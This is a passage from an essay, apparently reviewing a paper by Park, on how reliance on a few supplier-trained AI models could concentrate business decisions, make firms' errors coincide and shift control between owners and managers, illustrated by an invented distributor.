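Suppliers' influence is harder to defend where there is no safety question. In a second experiment, Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and environmental sustainability in eight business decisions. Before the final training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. Neither ranking was balanced. At the distributor, a system like the fully trained version might keep recommending Saturday deliveries because the repair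 shops want them, and the managers could not know that the preference came from a supplier's training.

They could overrule that preference by writing down that the staff's weekends come first. But Park suggests that firms may prefer to leave such arguments to the AI, because managers don't have to agree when a system rules out some of the options. Firms would then tend to delegate the contested decisions, and managers would get less practice at settling disputes. The paper doesn't test this, but the distributor's sales manager and warehouse foreman have argued about Saturdays for years and might well welcome leaving the decision to the AI.

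### Many firms and a few models

The invented industry has a hundred firms and is highly competitive by the usual measure, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. An industry with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with many small firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. If the firms within each group are the same size, this industry scores about 140.

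Now suppose three AI models account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the AI-determined activity. If we treat each model as one decision-maker, and each firm's people as another for the activity they still control, the score is about 1,740, which makes the industry's decisions twelve times as concentrated as its sales. That overstates the concentration, because two firms can give the same model opposite instructions. But it indicates how much the concentration of decisions could depend on how closely firms instruct the models, which the count of firms does not measure.

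Shared models also make firms' mistakes coincide. If thirty equal-sized firms misjudge demand for inner tubes by 10% each, for unrelated reasons, their combined orders will typically be wrong by about 2%, because some order too many and others too few. If they all rely on one model that overestimates demand by 10%, their combined orders will be 10% too high, and factories will hire people to meet demand that doesn't exist. No manager could notice the error from the firm's own orders, which would look like everyone else's.

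A supplier can change a model for all its customers at once, so the thirty firms might also change their behaviour in the same week without any of their managers deciding to. Park recommends that firms treat each new version as a change in how they are governed and repeat their tests. The distributor could keep a few dozen past decisions, including some about its staff and oldest suppliers, and check whether each new version makes them differently.

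### Owners who no longer need managers

Control could also move to owners, reversing the shift to managers that Berle and Means described. In a family firm, managers often have their own preferences and can quietly act on them. Suppose the distributor's main shareholder has said for years that she wants to keep the old suppliers, but her purchasing managers have kept finding reasons to drop them. An AI system could follow her wishes more closely. She would write them into its instructions, read a report each month and correct whatever she disliked.

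By the broad criterion, AI would determine most of this firm's purchasing. Yet the orders would respond to the owner's reasons more closely than they ever had under her managers, so on the tracking condition people would control the firm more than before. Fewer people would share that control, because decisions once made by eight managers would have passed to one owner.

She could do this only because one person can write instructions. A company with 100,000 shareholders has no such person, so the power would probably go to whoever wrote the instructions for them, most likely the chief executive. That would continue the shift of power from shareholders to managers that Berle and Means described. According to Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, they worried not only about shareholders' returns but also that professional managers were becoming a powerful class that neither shareholders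 nor the public could restrain, with serious consequences for American democracy. A chief executive who needs fewer managers also has fewer people who can object, delay or resign in protest.

### The view that owners have lost nothing

Some would say that none of this matters to most owners. They bought their shares for the income, and if an AI system earns them more than the old managers did, they have lost nothing they wanted.

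Economic theory gives this view some support. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that people are better off delegating a decision to someone better informed, provided that the other party's preferences are close enough to their own. On this account, the system's choices need to match the owner's wishes closely, but the delegate need not be a person. Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn found further evidence in 1985 among the kind of company Berle and Means wrote about. They compared 511 large American companies and found no significant relationship between ownership concentration and profitability, so companies whose shareholders had given up control did not, on average, seem to be less profitable.

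That evidence comes from companies whose human managers had careers to protect and whose shareholders could sell to a buyer who would replace those managers. It may not apply to firms that all rely on the same few systems. The argument also depends on owners being able to tell whether they are being served well. The distributor's family can compare this year's dividend with last year's, but a family that also values its suppliers and its standing in the town would have to look well beyond the accounts.

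The view is most convincing for owners who care only about income. The count of human-owned firms is the right statistic for them because it records who receives the profits, and it correctly shows no change in the invented industry. But employees, job applicants and suppliers deal with whoever makes the firm's decisions, whether or not the owners are content. If a factory has supplied the distributor for thirty years and suddenly receives no spring order, it doesn't help the factory that the same family still owns the shares.
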